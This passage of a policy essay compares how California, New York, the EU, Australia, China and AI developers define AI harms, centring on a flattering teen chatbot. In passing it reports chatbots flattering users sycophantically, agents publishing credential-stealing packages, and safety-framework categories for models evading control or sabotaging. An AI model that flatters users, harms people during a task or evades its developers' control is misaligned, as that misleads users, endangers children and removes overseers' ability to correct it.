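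AB 1709's advisory commission is a weaker check on the attorney general than its supporters expected. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, praised the e-Safety Advisory Commission as "an essential structure for ensuring accountability and consistency" when the bill still required the attorney general to adopt regulations "in consultation with" it. Legislators later deleted those words and had the commission advise "state government" instead of the attorney general. An attorney general can still ask for its help before adding a feature to the list but doesn't have to. The attorney general's office also enforces the definition, along with local prosecutors. The June version of the bill set penalties of up to $25,000 per child for negligent violations, so a platform that carelessly left a newly listed feature on for 1,000 children could have owed $25 million.

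Supporters said little about the delegation itself. Lowenthal presented the bill as regulation of "harmful product design", and EPIC (2026), a privacy group, commended the legislature for regulating design instead of banning access. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, opposed the bill before and after the change. Its *Amending AB 1709 Doesn’t Fix It* (2026) warned that the forbidden features would include "anything else the Attorney General designates". But EFF's letter asking the governor for a veto, *A.B. 1709* (2026), mostly attacked the parts that legislators wrote themselves. It argued that "addictive feeds" covers virtually every system for recommending posts, that the science of social media addiction is unsettled, and that age checks will push users to hand over identity documents. Those objections would still apply if the legislature had named every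 feature itself.

The attorney general had added no features by November 4, when Meta sued to block the law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Sues California Attorney General Bonta Over AB 1709 Ban* (2026). Lecher (2026) reports in *California’s new teen social media law challenged in court* that TikTok and Google have also sued.

### From social media to chatbots

The flattering chatbot falls outside AB 1709 as written. California defines a social media platform as one that connects users with each other, while a chatbot connects a user with a model. Its replies are not an "addictive feed" either, since that term covers media that users generate or share. To cover it, the attorney general would have to extend the law to chatbots and list flattery as an addictive feature. The bill arguably allows both, because it refers to any online service or app that makes addictive features available to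 under-16s. A chatbot company would answer that legislators dealt with chatbots separately, in SB 1119, during the same session.

The structure carries over to AI. A law describes the harm, names some examples, and lets an official add more. New York has used this structure for chatbots. On October 28, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law that prohibits "unsafe AI companion features" for users under 18 from January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lists twelve categories, including replies that claim human emotions, encourage secrecy, or "engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user". Each violation can cost up to $25,000. The law makes the cost-benefit calculation about the flattering chatbot irrelevant, because James would have to show only that the chatbot flattered someone whom the company knew to be a child, or whose age it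 had not properly checked.

One of the twelve categories lets the attorney general add, by regulation, "any other design feature that simulates companionship" or a personal relationship, or that deceives minors. This power is narrower than California's. If the developer replaced the flattery with a streak counter that resets when a teenager misses a day, New York's attorney general could not add it, because the counter does not simulate a relationship or deceive anyone. California's attorney general could if the counter were on a social media platform and there were evidence that streaks lead to compulsive use. If the chatbot instead showed a sad face whenever a teenager tried to leave, New York's attorney general could probably add that, but might not need to, because another category already covers emotional appeals.

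New York's law has fewer checks than California's. It creates no advisory commission and doesn't specify what evidence the attorney general needs before adding a feature. According to the New York State Senate, James's office worked closely with the sponsor, Senator Kristen Gonzalez, to develop the bill. The office can add to a list it helped write and sue companies under it. This makes good use of the office's expertise, but it leaves few people in a position to tell the attorney general that a definition is wrong.

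A state official can also make a definition clearer. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, complained that several of New York's categories are broad or undefined. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) quotes her asking "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The law lets the attorney general issue rules needed to carry it out. James could use such rules to explain, for instance, that a chatbot may tell a child she has solved an equation correctly but may not tell her she is the cleverest person it has ever met.

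### Defining a harm without a regulation

Attorneys general can also take a public position on what counts as harm without rulemaking. In December 2025, 42 of them told several major AI developers in a letter that "sycophantic and delusional outputs are dark patterns". California privacy law defines a *dark pattern* as a user interface with "the substantial effect of subverting or impairing user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice". A familiar example is a subscription that takes one click to start and twelve to cancel. The attorneys general used nearly the same phrase when they wrote that the chatbots' outputs "subvert or impair people's autonomy", fitting a new behaviour into a category the law already recognised.

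The letter bound nobody, and companies had no draft to comment on and no final regulation to challenge. A state that sues over flattery could still cite the letter in court as fair warning, as the Third Circuit did with the FTC's data-security guide in *Wyndham*. The letter may also have influenced legislators. The July version of SB 1119 required companies to prevent "excessively sycophantic" replies to children, and defined such replies using the dark-pattern wording about autonomy and choice. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the letter when it explained the problem to members.

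Ten months after the letter, eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults. If the companies in such cases settle, the settlement can contain a definition of harm that no legislature or regulator has adopted. In August 2026, a week before AB 1709 passed, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion to states that accused it of harming children. KALW's *California lawmakers vote to restrict social media features for kids* (2026) reports that the company also promised changes similar to those in the bill. The states got their result quickly, but Meta's rivals, its teenage users and groups such as EFF did not get the formal chance to comment that a regulation would have given them. Like the FTC's settlements, the agreement formally binds only the company that signed it.

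In New York, James announced a dedicated team for this work, the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency (ASSET) Unit, on November 17, 2026. According to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026), the unit will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act from January 1, help enforce the chatbot law and laws against AI-generated intimate images, and develop policy proposals. It will also give technical help to investigators elsewhere in the office. The state's new ban on unfair and abusive practices extends the unit's reach, and only the attorney general can sue under that part of the law, according to Orrick's *State Attorney General Update* (2026). The unit is too new to have a record, but it could therefore investigate a complaint about a chatbot, sue under an existing law and suggest the next bill.

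### European, Australian and Chinese designs

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, a power like the California attorney general's but with firmer limits. The act imposes strict duties on "high-risk" AI systems, and its Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas, such as education, employment and law enforcement. Under Article 7, the Commission can add a use if it is in one of those areas and poses at least as great a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights as the uses already listed. The Commission must consider how many people the system could hurt, whether they are vulnerable because of their age, how reversible the harm is, and what benefits the system brings. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can block an addition within three months, extendable by another three, and either can revoke the power.

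The Commission can't add a ninth area, and companionship is not one of the eight, so it couldn't put the flattering chatbot on the high-risk list, however strong the evidence. The act separately bans AI that exploits children's vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause significant harm. That ban might cover the flattery, but only the EU's legislators can add to the list of banned practices.

The Commission also has no power to amend the act's definition of a "serious incident". The definition includes serious harm to property, which seems to mean physical objects, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face might not count. According to LawAI, the Commission instead published guidelines stating that it considers serious cybersecurity breaches to be serious incidents. LawAI finds that reading compelling but notes that it binds neither companies nor courts. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in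 to the EU's AI Office, but not an incident two months earlier in which its agents flooded a public library of Ruby software with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI suspects that uncertainty about the definition was partly to blame.

Australia's eSafety Commissioner was the model for California's advisory commission but has far more power. Under the Online Safety Act 2021, industry associations draft codes for their own services, and the commissioner decides whether each one gives the public appropriate safeguards. If a code doesn't, the commissioner can write a binding standard in its place. The commissioner rejected two draft codes in 2023, and the standards that replaced them cover some generative AI services that could produce child abuse material. In September 2025 the commissioner registered further codes, which require companion chatbots to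 keep children out of conversations that are sexual or encourage self-harm. This design uses the companies' knowledge of their products for the first draft and leaves the final decision to an official who doesn't profit from them.

Australia divides responsibility differently for its ban on social media accounts for under-16s, which took effect in December 2025. A government minister decides which services to include or exempt, but must first seek the commissioner's advice. The government dropped its planned exemption for YouTube in July 2025, after the commissioner advised against it. California's legislators removed a similar consultation requirement from AB 1709.

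China's standard for generative AI is the only one of these designs that specifies exactly how a company must prove it has met the definition. A national committee on cybersecurity standards issued it as a technical document in 2024, and it became the basis of a national standard, GB/T 45654, that took effect in November 2025. The 2024 text lists 31 risks in five groups. They include discrimination, violations of people's privacy and other rights, and content that violates "socialist core values", which makes the standard a tool of censorship.

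Under that text, a company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that covers all 31 risks. When human reviewers check the answers to at least 1,000 of them, 90% must be acceptable. The company also tests the model on at least 300 questions that it should refuse, and it must refuse 95% of them. A model that refused everything would pass that test, so the company also uses at least 300 questions that the model should answer, and it may refuse no more than 5% of those. The standard is formally voluntary, but Chinese regulators use its tests when they decide whether to let a company offer a chatbot to the public.

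An engineer could run a similar test for flattery every night, sending the chatbot 300 messages from imaginary teenagers and failing it if more than 15 replies flatter them. But the harm in the hypothetical case builds up over weeks of use, so a chatbot could pass a test of individual replies and still keep one teenager in 200 awake.

| Design | Who can add a harm | Main limit | Could the official add the flattery feature? |
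|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 1709 | Attorney general | Feature must probably lead to compulsive use | Perhaps, after extending the law to chatbots |
| New York, chatbot law | Attorney general | Feature must simulate companionship or deceive minors | No need, because the legislature listed flattery |
| EU, high-risk list | European Commission | Eight fixed areas, and Parliament or Council can block | No |
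| Australia, codes and standards | eSafety Commissioner, usually after an industry draft | Must concern online safety matters within the 2021 act | Unclear |
| China, generative AI standard | Government standards bodies | No independent check comparable to the others | Yes, by revising the standard |

### How much a legislature can delegate

The US Constitution gives federal legislative power to Congress, and the Supreme Court has long held that Congress cannot give it away. In practice, the Court requires only that Congress supply an *intelligible principle* to guide the official. It has struck down statutes for lacking one only in 1935. One of those statutes let the president approve "codes of fair competition" that industry groups had written. The Court contrasted it with the FTC's power over unfair methods of competition, which the FTC had to exercise through formal complaints, hearings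 and evidence. An American law that copied Australia's industry codes would therefore need clear criteria for approving the codes.

The Court kept this lenient test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission to charge telecommunications companies to subsidise service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. The challengers argued that Congress should have capped the amount. The Court held, by six votes to three, that Congress had done enough by making clear the general policy and the limits of the Commission's power. A federal law worded like AB 1709 would probably pass this test, particularly if its opening description limits every addition. A law that let an official ban "any AI harm", with no further guidance, would be far riskier.

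That case limits only Congress. State constitutions control how much power a state legislature can give to an attorney general, and some state courts are stricter. In 1978 Florida's supreme court struck down a comparable power, which let a state commission designate "areas of critical state concern" and restrict building there. The court held that legislators had to set the priorities themselves. In 2020 Michigan's supreme court found that the words "reasonable" and "necessary" did not sufficiently limit the governor's emergency powers. California's courts ask whether the legislature has settled the fundamental policy question and given adequate direction for carrying it out. AB 1709 looks fairly safe on that test, because legislators themselves decided to keep features that cause compulsive use away from under-16s.

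The most relevant warning in New York is a 2014 ruling by the state's highest court, which struck down a New York City health board rule that banned restaurants from selling sugary drinks in containers larger than 16 ounces. The court ruled against the board because it had weighed health against cost and consumer choice without guidance from legislators. James would have a firmer basis for adding a chatbot feature, since the legislature named eleven categories and described what else could qualify. But if James listed a feature that many teenagers enjoy and that harms few of them, a company would cite the soft-drinks case.

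Even when a delegation is valid, judges decide how far it extends. For 40 years, federal courts generally accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended that practice. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they can still find an agency's reasoning persuasive. If the FTC argued that "substantial injury" includes emotional dependence on a chatbot, a judge who disagreed would not have to defer to the agency.

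The Supreme Court treated express delegations differently. Congress can authorise an agency to define a term or fill in details, and a judge then checks that the agency stayed within its power and reasoned properly. The wording of a harm definition therefore affects how much is left to the judge. If a statute only banned "addictive features", a judge would decide whether a streak counter was one. If it also let an official define other addictive features by regulation, the judge would uphold a definition that was within the statute and adequately reasoned, even if the judge would have chosen differently.

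*Loper Bright* doesn't control how state courts read state laws, but California's supreme court made a similar distinction in 1998. The court gives much more weight to a regulation that an official makes under an express power than to an official's opinion of what a law means. The letter from the 42 attorneys general was such an opinion, so a California judge could consider it and still decide that flattery is not a dark pattern.

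## The case for the legislature

An attorney general who adds a feature to a list of harms is making a value judgment as well as a factual one. Researchers could establish that the flattering chatbot makes 5,000 teenagers lose sleep and friends, but not that this harm is worth $2,000 per teenager, or that other teenagers' enjoyment of the flattery should count against it. The main argument for the legislature is that voters elect legislators to make these value judgments. The FTC must also show that an injury outweighs the benefits before it can call a practice unfair, while a legislature can decide that no company should flatter lonely 14-year-olds to keep them online, even if the benefits are greater.

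Voters elect most attorneys general too, but a legislator who feels strongly about a harm has to persuade a majority in two chambers and usually a governor. California's SB 1119, the 2026 law on companion chatbots and children, passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla. A parent in San Diego can look up how her representatives voted. She still has to judge them on their whole records, as New Yorkers do with James, so recorded votes make legislators only slightly more accountable.

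A written list also gives companies fair notice. Wyndham and LabMD fought the FTC in court over what the word "unfair" required of their computer systems. SB 1119 lists fourteen chatbot behaviours, and engineers have more than nine months to study them before the ban starts.

Legislators bargain over a list of AI harms largely in public. The California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) opposed an early draft but called the legislature the place "where all stakeholders can have a seat at the table", unlike a ballot measure. The bill's opponents included startups worried about costs, while some children's groups wanted it stronger. Anyone can compare the published drafts to see what each side won.

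The last round of bargaining over a bill can move too fast for most people to follow. Legislators amended SB 53, California's law on the most capable AI models, on September 5, 2025, six days before a committee hearing. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned in its *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions.

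### Adam's Law

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119 on September 10, 2026. Its other name, Adam's Law, honours Adam Raine, a California teenager who died in 2025 after what the bill's authors describe as coaching by ChatGPT. Most of its duties begin on July 1, 2027. The enacted text, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, contains both a general definition of harm and a list of specific behaviours. The general definition, "covered harm", has four parts, each of which must result from a child's use of a companion chatbot:

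- physical or financial harm that is reasonably foreseeable
- psychological or emotional harm to "a reasonable child" that is both severe and reasonably foreseeable
- a highly offensive intrusion on privacy rights that state or federal law protects
- discrimination that violates state or federal law

The parts on privacy and discrimination rely on existing law. The part on emotional harm is a new choice that goes further than the FTC's 1980 statement, which ordinarily excludes such harm.

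The "reasonable child" is a version of the reasonable person, the imagined ordinary adult whom courts use to judge whether someone was careless. The statute doesn't define the phrase, and "child" includes everyone under 18, so a court will have to decide how old the imagined child is. It would probably choose the user's own age. Under this standard, companies don't have to plan for reactions nobody could expect, but it could also exclude the children at greatest risk. If a chatbot drives a depressed boy to despair but would only annoy most of his classmates, the company can argue that no reasonable child would have suffered severe harm. That argument would fail if the boy injured himself, because the standard doesn't apply to physical harm.

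Companies will mainly use the general definition as a checklist. Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, an operator must summarise its evaluations of each covered harm and reasonably mitigate any risks it identifies. An earlier draft also imposed a duty to ensure that the chatbot posed no "unreasonable risk" of a covered harm to a minor, but legislators deleted that duty.

The list of behaviours is more demanding. An operator that admits children must take "reasonable measures" to stop its chatbot from doing any of fourteen things. Several concern physical danger, such as encouraging self-harm or disordered eating, or discouraging a child from raising a safety concern with a suitable adult. Others concern manipulation, such as claiming to be conscious, expressing romantic interest in a child, discouraging breaks, or encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional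 support. A prosecutor can sue over these without proving that any child was harmed. Legislators also chose defaults that only a parent can change, including a limit of one hour per session and two hours per day.

### The flattering chatbot under two statutes

The general definition does not clearly settle the flattering chatbot case. Lost sleep is plausibly a physical harm, but lost friendships count only if the emotional harm is severe, and the text supports two readings of that requirement. The company would argue that a feature that leaves 199 teenagers in 200 unharmed does not severely harm a reasonable child. A prosecutor would reply that severity depends on how badly an ordinary teenager suffers when she loses her friends, regardless of how many teenagers lose them.

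The list makes the case simpler because one of its fourteen behaviours is "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context". A prosecutor would only have to compare the praise with what prompted it and show that the company had not taken reasonable measures to prevent such praise, without having to put a monetary value on a friendship.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) describes an earlier draft with a more elaborate definition. A reply was "sycophantic" if it validated a user's preferences or desires with the primary purpose or effect of "optimizing engagement", and "excessively sycophantic" if it did so to an extent likely to subvert or impair the user's autonomy, decisions or choices. The final law contains neither term. Dropping them makes a violation easier to prove, since a prosecutor no longer needs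 evidence about engagement or autonomy. It also narrows the ban, because a chatbot can be sycophantic without complimenting the user, by agreeing when the user is wrong.

New York's S 9051-B, the chatbot law that Hochul signed in October, prohibits both "flattery or sycophancy" and defines neither. This table applies the three wordings to replies that a teenager might receive:

| Reply | SB 1119, earlier draft | SB 1119, enacted | New York, S 9051-B |
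|---|---|---|---|
| Calls her dull essay brilliant | Only if it serves engagement and is likely to impair her judgment | Yes | Yes |
| Agrees she was right in a quarrel she started | Same test | Probably not | Yes, if this is sycophancy |
| Congratulates her on solving an equation | Very unlikely | No | Probably not, but the text has no exception for deserved praise |

California's penalties depend on another undefined phrase, "affected child". Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation. If only the 5,000 harmed teenagers are affected, the flattering chatbot's company could owe at most $25 million for one violation. If all one million teenagers who used the feature are affected, the maximum is $5 billion. A family can also sue if its child suffered actual harm, but emotional harm must amount to "serious emotional distress", which many of the 5,000 could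 not show.

The one-hour default might help these teenagers more than the ban on flattery, though that depends on how many parents turn the limit off. It resembles the cheaper remedy the FTC could have sought, which was to stop the flattery after an hour of conversation.

New York's list covers far more than chatbots that act as friends. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) applies to almost any generative AI that holds a continuing conversation. It exempts customer service and research tools, but only if they cannot respond on other topics. A general-purpose chatbot may not give a 17-year-old its "personal opinions", so it could not say which of two opening sentences it prefers for her essay. It may not suggest that it is a human character, which seems to rule out a history tutor that plays Abraham Lincoln. It also may not use personal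 matters she told it more than twelve hours earlier, even if she wants it to remember that she struggles with fractions.

The Business Council of New York State complained in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier draft covered tutoring and language-learning tools that posed none of the dangers the bill was meant to address. The council represents businesses, but the enacted wording largely supports its complaint. Legislators wrote a precise list of features and applied it to a very broad class of products. They also kept a state official involved by empowering the attorney general to add features and issue regulations. The ban starts on January 1, 2027, but the attorney general's office can issue the regulations needed to implement it before then.

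### Taking power back from officials

California's legislators have several times proposed to let officials fill in the details of an AI law and then changed their minds. The clearest example is AB 1064, a 2025 bill on children and AI. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) describes the April draft, which would have created a nine-member standards board. The governor, the Senate and the Assembly would each have appointed three members. By 2028 the board would have issued criteria for sorting children's AI products into four risk levels by weighing their foreseeable harms against their expected benefits. The bill itself placed some products in the "prohibited" level, including chatbots that could foreseeably cause a "harmful ongoing emotional attachment".

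By the time the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) analysed the bill for a hearing that July, legislators had removed the board and made the draft's examples of prohibited products the full definition of what the law covered. In September they narrowed the bill again. According to the California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), it now applied only to companion chatbots foreseeably capable of the "most egregiously harmful behaviors", such as encouraging a child to commit violence or self-harm.

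Newsom vetoed the bill but promised to help develop another one the following year. Under the final draft, a company could be sure of complying only by keeping children out, because users can talk almost any chatbot into misbehaving. SB 1119 avoids this problem by requiring companies to take reasonable measures against the listed behaviours, instead of requiring that the chatbot be incapable of them.

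SB 53 changed in a similar way. An earlier version let the attorney general adjust, by regulation, which developers the law covered. Legislators removed that power, one of several changes to satisfy opponents. The state's Department of Technology now reviews the definitions every year and recommends updates, but only the legislature can adopt them. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. If a company found a way to train an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, the department could only recommend a lower threshold.

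Legislators wrote the audit rules in SB 1119 themselves, after earlier versions had left them to the attorney general. The April 2026 draft required the attorney general to adopt regulations, which would have involved "significant costs", according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). The version before the Assembly committee on July 1 still left the audit rules to the attorney general, and a later one gave the office a general power to issue regulations. The enacted law contains no such power, and it specifies what each audit report must cover. Existing chatbots need a first audit by January 1, 2029, and another every two years. Companies with less than $500 million in revenue are exempt until 2032.

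The attorney general still enforces SB 1119 and must set up a way for the public to submit complaints. But the office receives only a summary of each audit unless it has cause to request the full report. Legislators kept control of the definition of harm, but they dropped a requirement for the attorney general to publish an annual report with recommendations for policymakers. That report could have helped them update the definition by alerting them to harms missing from their list.

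These changes don't follow a consistent principle. Legislators removed the attorney general's rulemaking power from SB 1119, but in the same session they let the office designate more features as addictive under AB 1709.

### Counting deaths and dollars

SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk", and legislators defined that term partly by numbers. The law covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

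- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The rewritten text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies this definition almost word for word.

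Numerical thresholds help give developers fair notice, and they spared legislators a long argument about which disasters are catastrophic. But the thresholds specify only how bad an outcome must be, not how likely. A developer might estimate a 1-in-10 chance of 60 deaths from one model and a 1-in-1,000 chance of 10,000 deaths from another. Both death tolls meet the threshold, and the expected toll is six deaths for the first model and ten for the second. The developer would still have to guess whether either risk is "material".

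The three routes exclude many disasters that meet the numerical test. If doctors followed a model's advice on a drug dose and 200 patients died, the deaths would probably fall outside the definition, because nobody made a weapon, the model remained under control, and an honest mistake is not murder or assault. A model that helped a terrorist build a conventional bomb would also fail the weapons test, even if the bomb killed 60 people.

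Legislators explicitly excluded other losses. A fall in share prices doesn't count as property damage, so a model could cause a $50 billion fall in the stock market without reaching the $1 billion threshold. Lawful federal government activity is also exempt, which would include a lawful military strike planned with a model, however many people it killed. Information is exempt too if it was already publicly available in a similar form from a source other than this kind of AI model. But New York's definition of property includes "intangible property", so destroyed data could count there if it was valuable enough.

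Some of these exclusions are sensible, because a law on the most capable models doesn't need to cover every medical error, and other laws deal with bombs and hospitals. Harms that accumulate gradually are a bigger omission. If a chatbot contributed to one suicide a week for two years, 104 people would die, but no single incident would come near the threshold. To cover such a pattern, a legislature would need a separate law with its own measure of harm.

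### Keeping a list up to date

The usual objection to a statutory list is that it becomes outdated. Congress gave the same reason in 1914 for refusing to list unfair business practices, and AI products change much faster than businesses did then. A company can replace a forbidden feature within days, while a legislature may meet for only part of the year.

Defenders of the legislature can answer that California amended its first companion chatbot law within a year. Newsom signed that law, SB 243, on October 13, 2025 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025). It required every operator to have a protocol for conversations about suicide. For users it knew were minors, an operator also had to disclose that they were talking to AI, remind them every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. Less than eleven months later, SB 1119 replaced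 those rules for minors. It turned the three-hour reminder into a one-hour default limit and extended the rules to behaviours such as flattery and simulated romance. New York's chatbot bill took only nine months from introduction to signature, and the state's legislators halved the RAISE Act's threshold for deaths before the act took effect.

This process was slower than the signing dates suggest. SB 1119's main duties start almost 21 months after Newsom signed SB 243, and existing chatbots may not face an audit until 2029. SB 1119 also seems to leave a six-month gap in the rules for minors. It deletes SB 243's rules without delaying the deletion, which would normally take effect on January 1, 2027, but the replacement rules don't start until July 1, 2027. Legislators could fix such a mistake with an urgent bill, but they would have to notice it and find the votes.

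Legislators don't update every law. SB 300, a bill to revise SB 243's rule on sexual content, passed the Senate but stalled in the Assembly in August 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 300* (2026). SB 1119 covered some of the same ground, so this may have mattered little. SB 53 is a more worrying example. In July 2026, the break-in at Hugging Face exposed a weakness in SB 53's definition of a reportable incident, and the session ended the next month without a fix. When chatbots hurt children, legislators hear from grieving parents, can name a law after a victim and vote almost unanimously. A technical flaw in a reporting rule has no such constituency, so the legislature's speed on SB 243 is a poor guide to how fast it will act on less visible harms.

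SB 1119 offers some protection against this by combining a list with a general definition. Suppose the flattering chatbot's developer replaced the flattery with a streak counter. A prosecutor could argue that the counter suggests the child "needs to return frequently", which is one of the fourteen behaviours. If a court disagreed, the operator would still have to consider the counter in its risk assessment, as long as it was a substantial modification. But the operator has to mitigate only the risks that the assessment identifies, and the attorney general can no longer issue a regulation specifying what the assessment should have found. Legislators have therefore left the company to define much of the harm they did not foresee.

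## The case for the developer

Leaving unforeseen harms to the developer can be a deliberate choice. A developer normally learns of a new behaviour first, because it tests a model before anyone outside can use it. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in its unreleased model Astra. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the evidence included internal tests from the previous few days, and the company had reached its conclusion the night before. At that point, an attorney general or a legislature would have had no complaint or incident to investigate.

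A developer can also change its definition quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its safety framework between February 24 and July 8, 2026. California, by comparison, took almost eleven months to replace its first companion chatbot law.

A real case similar to the flattering chatbot shows both how quickly a developer can act and the limits of that speed. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version praised users far too readily. Users complained, and the company began withdrawing the update on April 28. No official or legislature could have acted that fast. But OpenAI had also missed a chance to prevent the problem. It admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that some of its testers had thought the model felt slightly off before the launch. The company went ahead because people in a trial seemed to like the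 update, and it had no specific test for sycophancy.

Developers can also disagree with each other, so no single view of harm binds everyone. If New York is wrong to stop chatbots from sharing opinions with 17-year-olds, every chatbot in the state must still follow the rule. If three developers decide for themselves, one might ban flattery, another might let users switch it off, and the third might keep it. Researchers could then compare how well similar teenagers sleep when they use each product. This argument is most convincing when the people who choose a product are the ones it might hurt. It is weak for biological weapons, because the victims of an attack have no say in which model the terrorist uses. It is only a little stronger for a 13-year-old who has never compared two companies' policies.

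### Where developers write their definitions

Developers define harm in three kinds of document. One is the *usage policy*, which lists what customers may not do with a model. OpenAI's policies in 2025, for example, prohibited using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying. A developer can close the account of a customer it catches breaking the policy. A separate company that runs a companion app on the developer's model is also a customer, so the developer could forbid the app from flattering teenagers.

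A *behaviour specification* describes how a model should act, and the developer uses it in training. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec, and Anthropic's is called a constitution. These documents contain many of the developers' decisions about everyday harms. In the January 2026 constitution, Anthropic wrote that its model Claude should not flatter users or try to maximise their engagement. But training doesn't guarantee that a model will behave as specified. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users.

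A *safety framework* covers only the most severe risks and governs the developer's own decisions about building and releasing models. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company identifies how a model could contribute to a disaster, then sets a threshold of ability at which the danger becomes serious. A model reaches the "high" threshold for biological weapons if it gives people with basic technical training meaningfully more help in making a known biological threat than the tools available in 2021 did. Staff test new models against the thresholds. A group of senior employees reviews the results and recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decision. Outside experts may advise but have no vote.

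### What the safety frameworks track

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which Google DeepMind uses for its models, also rely on capability thresholds. The companies track overlapping but different risks. OpenAI wrote its second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with Californian and European law.

| Framework | Main risks it tracks | Treatment of manipulation |
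|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Left to other policies |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation | Listed, but with no levels of risk |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Left to other policies and research |
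| Google, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, AI that undermines human control | One "exploratory" threshold |

A developer can act on a risk that is not covered by its thresholds. None of the Anthropic thresholds in the table is specifically about hacking, but the company restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the model's ability to find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself.

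Even where the lists agree, the companies can draw the line in different places. All three worry about AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's threshold includes a doubling of the rate of progress that is plausibly due to automation. OpenAI's "critical" threshold includes producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months in a row. Google has a threshold for progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" but gives no number. If AI made progress three times as fast, Anthropic would probably have to treat its threshold as met, progress would fall short of OpenAI's measure of speed, and Google would have to decide what "substantially" means.

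The companies' definitions of severe harm are also far narrower than the law's. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework reserves the term for thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. This economic threshold is more than a hundred times the $1 billion in SB 53. Anthropic gives no number and refers to dangers such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". The flattering chatbot's $10 million of harm falls far short of both definitions. Its developer would have to address flattery through its behaviour specification, which SB 53 does not require it to publish or follow.

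### How OpenAI dropped persuasion

OpenAI's first framework tracked persuasion, the risk that a model could become dangerously good at changing people's minds. The company removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025, when it adopted five criteria for the risks it tracks. There must be a plausible path to severe harm, a way to measure the model's ability, and a possible outcome bad enough to meet the definition of severe harm. The harm must also be one that people could not already cause without advanced AI, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

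OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit these criteria and that many of its dangers needed society-wide solutions. It would instead address persuasion through the Model Spec, a ban on political campaigning and investigations of influence operations. The explanation is reasonable for a document about mass casualties, since false beliefs usually spread gradually and people can correct some of them. But OpenAI both wrote and applied the criteria. Fortune (2025) reported that experts disagreed about the new framework as a whole. Some praised its clearer categories, while others, including former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, were concerned about the changes.

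Google DeepMind did the opposite five months later. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported that the company had added "harmful manipulation" to its framework and developed new tests for it, some with human participants. The current version covers models that could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. Google thinks this harm would happen relatively slowly and that society could defend itself, and it uses those points to argue against very costly security measures. OpenAI's similar criterion helped keep persuasion off its list altogether.

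Manipulation has since returned to one of OpenAI's documents. The company's May 2026 framework is also the public summary of its commitments under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which covers manipulation. In the single paragraph on the subject, OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and prefers to monitor models after release instead of testing them beforehand. European regulators got OpenAI to list the risk again, but the company still decides how to measure it and has so far set no threshold that a model could fail.

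### California's two approaches

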